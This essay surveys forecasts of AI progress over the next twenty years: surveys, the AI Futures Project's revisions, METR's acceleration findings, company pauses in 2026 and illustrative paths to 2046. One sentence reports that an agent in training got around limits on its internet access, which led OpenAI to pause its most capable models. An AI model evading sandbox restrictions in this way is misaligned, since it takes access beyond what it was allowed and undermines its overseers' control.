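Some delays are deliberate. Regulators make drug companies prove that a medicine works, and courts can hold doctors responsible for bad decisions, even ones that software suggested. These rules can delay useful products, but they also prevent harm and may give people enough confidence to use new technology.

Safety tests can slow AI development itself. If a company takes four months to develop a model and two months to test it, dropping the tests would make each cycle 1.5 times as fast. If AI cut development to two weeks and the tests still took two months, dropping them would make the cycle five times as fast. The pressure to shorten tests therefore grows as research speeds up. A developer can avoid some of the delay by starting the next model during the tests, unless safety rules also restrict training or internal use.

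MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that compulsory testing before release could slow the fastest period of AI progress and give governments more time to respond. They add that such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries without them could gain an advantage.

In 2026, companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in August it stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks over the summer.

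OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about eight weeks after the September incident, so it had at least resumed releases by then. Even if all progress had stopped for those eight weeks, the loss at the recent pace would have been about two ECI points. A pause of this length hardly matters over twenty years, but repeated or longer pauses would, especially if they covered several companies. A single serious accident could cause such pauses.

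### How slow use can slow development

Slow adoption can also slow AI development, because developers need revenue to justify buying more chips. If revenue keeps roughly tripling every year, after four years it will be about 81 times as high, compared with about 5 times if it grows by half every year. With the slower growth, investors may stop paying for ever larger data centres.

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the share of firms that use AI, so most of the growth must come from customers who spend more, such as software companies that run many agents. This can continue for a while, but eventually AI companies will need hospitals, builders and public offices to spend heavily too.

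Developers also learn from use. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption limits the speed of innovation. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once every 100,000 miles. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 encounters one 50 times a year, while a fleet of 10,000 encounters one 5,000 times. Developers learn much faster from the larger fleet, but a city may not allow it until they have learned enough from the smaller one to make the cars safe.

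This feedback is weak for AI research, because the companies that build the models are also among their heaviest users. When an agent fails at a programming task at OpenAI or Anthropic, its developers get useful data the same day, whether or not any hospital has adopted AI. Slow adoption is therefore a much greater obstacle to AI that can do nursing or management than to AI that can write code and run experiments.

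## Forecasts for the next twenty years

Most AI forecasts give a date for one event, such as the first AI that can do everything a person can. Few cover how fast AI will progress before or after that event. To compare forecasts, readers need to know when each one was made, exactly what the forecaster expected, and whether they assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better than people, assuming science continues without disruption. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median estimate of the year by which this has a 50% chance of happening was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The next survey, run in December 2024 and published in 2026, gave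 2042.

The expected wait therefore fell by 20 years in two calendar years, from 38 years to 24 and then to 18. The newest answers are almost two years old and predate the widespread use of coding agents.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

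If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and even odds that it comes by 2050 assuming it comes at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. To count as general, the AI must also assemble a complicated model car, so the second date depends on robotics too.

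In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked how fast AI will be progressing, which none of these questions covers. Participants estimated the chance that growth in *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters. If METR is right that Anthropic's rate of progress has since doubled, the company is already about halfway to a tripling on a related measure, with more than two years left.

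Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine came from universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first get very good at programming and then at AI research. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

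Company researchers may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models, or people who expect it may be more likely to join those companies. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. The sample is also skewed towards people interested in the subject, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI.

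Four interviewees measured progress by task length. They expected models to advance from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. Little more than a year later, the best models reached task lengths of about a working week on METR's tasks, though those tasks are tidier than real research projects.

Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep models for internal use if those models can do AI research. Outside forecasters would then be judging progress by older models than the ones doing the research.

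### Models and individual judgements

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and revises them often. In its April 2025 scenario, AI research accelerates dramatically in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028.

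In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A major reason was that the new model predicted less help from AI before coding was fully automated. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

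By August 2026 the group expected coding automation somewhat sooner. One of its methods assumes that the gain from AI assistance in coding grows exponentially:

u − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift in coding, u is the uplift after t months, and d is the number of months the gain (u − 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today and a doubling time of 5 months. He guessed that uplift would reach 20 when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

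Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the methods weren't fully independent because he had guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views.

METR's November report then changed the forecast much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

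In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast, the speedup the group now infers from METR's report.

The group got a new date of mid-2028 by extending the productivity gains that staff report, and one of late 2027 by extending Anthropic's automation index. It also reran its own model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and got a median date of February 2027. Such futures were very unlikely in the model, so that date comes from a small and unusual subset of its simulations.

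The revision depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR thought the overall pace could be as low as 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have multiplied the pace by 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi, so no drastic revision would be needed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

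In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. *Mother Jones* calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier, even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI.

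Before METR's visit, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He relies mostly on public benchmarks. On one that tests whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, AI systems improved small models through further training. Those models scored 25–28%, while versions trained by people scored 51%.

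Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he argues that most AI research consists of enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, machines could advance the field without great originality, though more slowly than with it. He forecasts who could do the work but doesn't estimate how fast progress would be afterwards.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet, according to HotNews.ro. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now claims to be making "strong progress", but the date is still a target with no stated probability.

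Twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They set no date for full automation but take seriously the possibility that it will come within the next few years.

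The paper also estimates that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A large training run can take more than twice that long today, and according to the paper, it is unclear how far developers could get around this delay.

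The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This is slightly earlier than in the compute-slowdown model, where growth in computing power begins to fall in about 2028.

### Different events and different conditions

These forecasts cover several events:

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date | Assumption about acceleration |
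|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better than people | 50% chance by 2042 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 | None stated |
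| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its successor alone | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Recent trends continue |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | September 2026 | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively | Recent trends continue |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | AI already speeds up research |
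| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Research keeps accelerating |

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put the 50% date for full automation of every occupation at 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have thought about people who prefer a human nurse or judge, but the question was about whether automation would be feasible. The difference probably reflects how respondents reacted to the wording as well as what they believe about AI.

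A forecast can also depend on whether anyone slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2028 if nobody does, and a 30% chance that somebody will. If a slowdown would certainly delay the event past 2028, the overall chance is 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, a reader shouldn't treat a forecast that rules out slowdowns as a prediction of what will happen.

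Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, which is mostly about how soon AI will be able to do the work. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to do better than top experts at nearly every task, while the Forecasting Research Institute's easier milestone requires it to do better than nine in ten professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, and the Institute's experts expect theirs around 2050. The expert panel answered before METR's report and allowed for slowdowns, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

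### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of benchmark scores have a better record than forecasts of social effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews people's predictions for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group thought it had described the automation of coding in early 2026 well, but that its section on mid-2026 was inaccurate. In the scenario, by then China had merged its AI projects and made computing power a top national priority, and the leading American company was secure against skilled criminal hackers, but neither seems to have happened.

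Three months later, the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments are compatible because the August one covered many measures, while the November one covered only AI's contribution to the pace at Anthropic. But Naam's figures from OpenAI show that real work is still behind the scenario. He points out that, according to influential forecasts, AI should next year be completing tasks that would take a person years.

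Experts have often underestimated AI progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The most pessimistic version of the compute-slowdown forecast also already seems wrong.

Extending a recent trend can also produce forecasts that are too high. In July 2026, Wiblin calculated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year and that, if this continued, it would match the whole world's output in early 2028. At that rate, revenue would have grown from $47 billion a year in May to about $100 billion by the end of July, but Reuters reported just over $65 billion. Revenue was still growing extraordinarily fast, but within months it had fallen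 behind the trend.

Ajeya Cotra of METR made a closer prediction. Clark reports that she thought it reasonable to expect AI to manage tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November result was about a working week. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would grow to roughly 50 hours by the end of December, which is half her figure, or about one doubling behind.

Forecasters can also change their minds more than the evidence warrants. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was preparing a video on why people expected AGI later than before, and the mood changed as he finished it. Throughout this period, though, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its recent rate.

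The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates back by several years in December 2025 and brought them forward by a year or more in November 2026. The second change was at least made in response to new measurements, but both changes were large, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single edition.

### Three paths to 2046

The three paths below show how much progress different assumptions would bring between the start of 2027 and the end of 2046. They are arithmetic, not predictions, and use years of progress at the recent pace:

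- At a constant pace, 20 calendar years bring 20 years of progress.
- If the pace halves from 2031, the total is 4 + 16 × 0.5 = 12.
- If the pace is constant except for one year at ten times the speed, the total is 19 + 10 = 29.

In the table, the fast year is 2028. Choosing a different year would change the intermediate figures but not the final one.

| Path | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
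|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Half pace from 2031 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| One year at ten times the pace | 13 | 19 | 29 |

The constant path most resembles the assumptions behind forecasts that extend existing trends, such as Clark's and the mid-2028 extrapolation. But those forecasts extend the trends by only about two years, and Clark expects the future to be nearly impossible to forecast once AI automates its own research.

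Ord's view is closer to the second path, but he expects the slowdown to start earlier. If the pace halved at the beginning of 2027, the total would be 10. The compute-slowdown model also belongs with the second path.

The third path resembles the "bumpy" scenario from Forethought, whose simulation gave an 18% chance of a year at least that fast after full automation. The AI Futures Project expects more progress than this path allows, because in its forecasts AI developed during the fast period speeds up later research.

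One year at ten times the usual pace would add nine years' worth of progress, while a pace that doubled in 2027 and stayed there would add 20 by 2046. Progress over the two decades could therefore depend more on whether the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic lasts and spreads to other companies than on whether AI has a single very fast year.

The surveys don't correspond to any of the paths because they give a date for AGI but no estimate of how much progress it requires. Suppose AGI is 12 years of progress away at the recent pace. It arrives at the end of 2038 on the constant path, at the end of 2046 on the slower one, and at the end of 2029 if 2028 is the fast year. If it is only three years of progress away, the first two paths reach it at the end of 2029 and the third reaches it in early 2028. Two people could therefore agree about what AI still lacks and give dates 17 years apart,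 or expect the same pace and disagree about how much progress remains.

### Why the 2040s are mostly blank

Forecasts that predict an intelligence explosion tend to end soon after it. *AI 2027* describes people starting to colonise space by the early 2030s, if they keep control of AI, but doesn't describe the 2040s. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that self-improving AI was like an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nobody can see. Forecasting models are also of little help, because they rely on measurements of human researchers and present-day chips that machines could make out of date within a few years.

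People who expect slower progress have more reason to write about the 2040s, but they usually offer only a date or a broad comparison. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That suggests a very large effect on society but leaves open which jobs, diseases or institutions AI would change.

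*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is one of the few scenarios that extend to 2040. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation that it considers plausible enough to aim for, rather than as a forecast.

Forecasting errors also grow over longer periods. If the average pace could be anything from half to double the recent one, the next two years will bring as much progress as one to four years at the recent pace, and the next twenty will bring as much as ten to forty. Experts already disagree about the extent and timing of advances in specialised fields by 2028–2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some abilities also appear suddenly even when average scores rise smoothly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people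 prompted them to work step by step.

Forecasters also learn little from predictions about the 2040s, because nobody can check them until most of the twenty-year period is over. By contrast, forecasters can check a prediction for 2028 within about two years and correct the method behind it, as the AI Futures Project has done several times.
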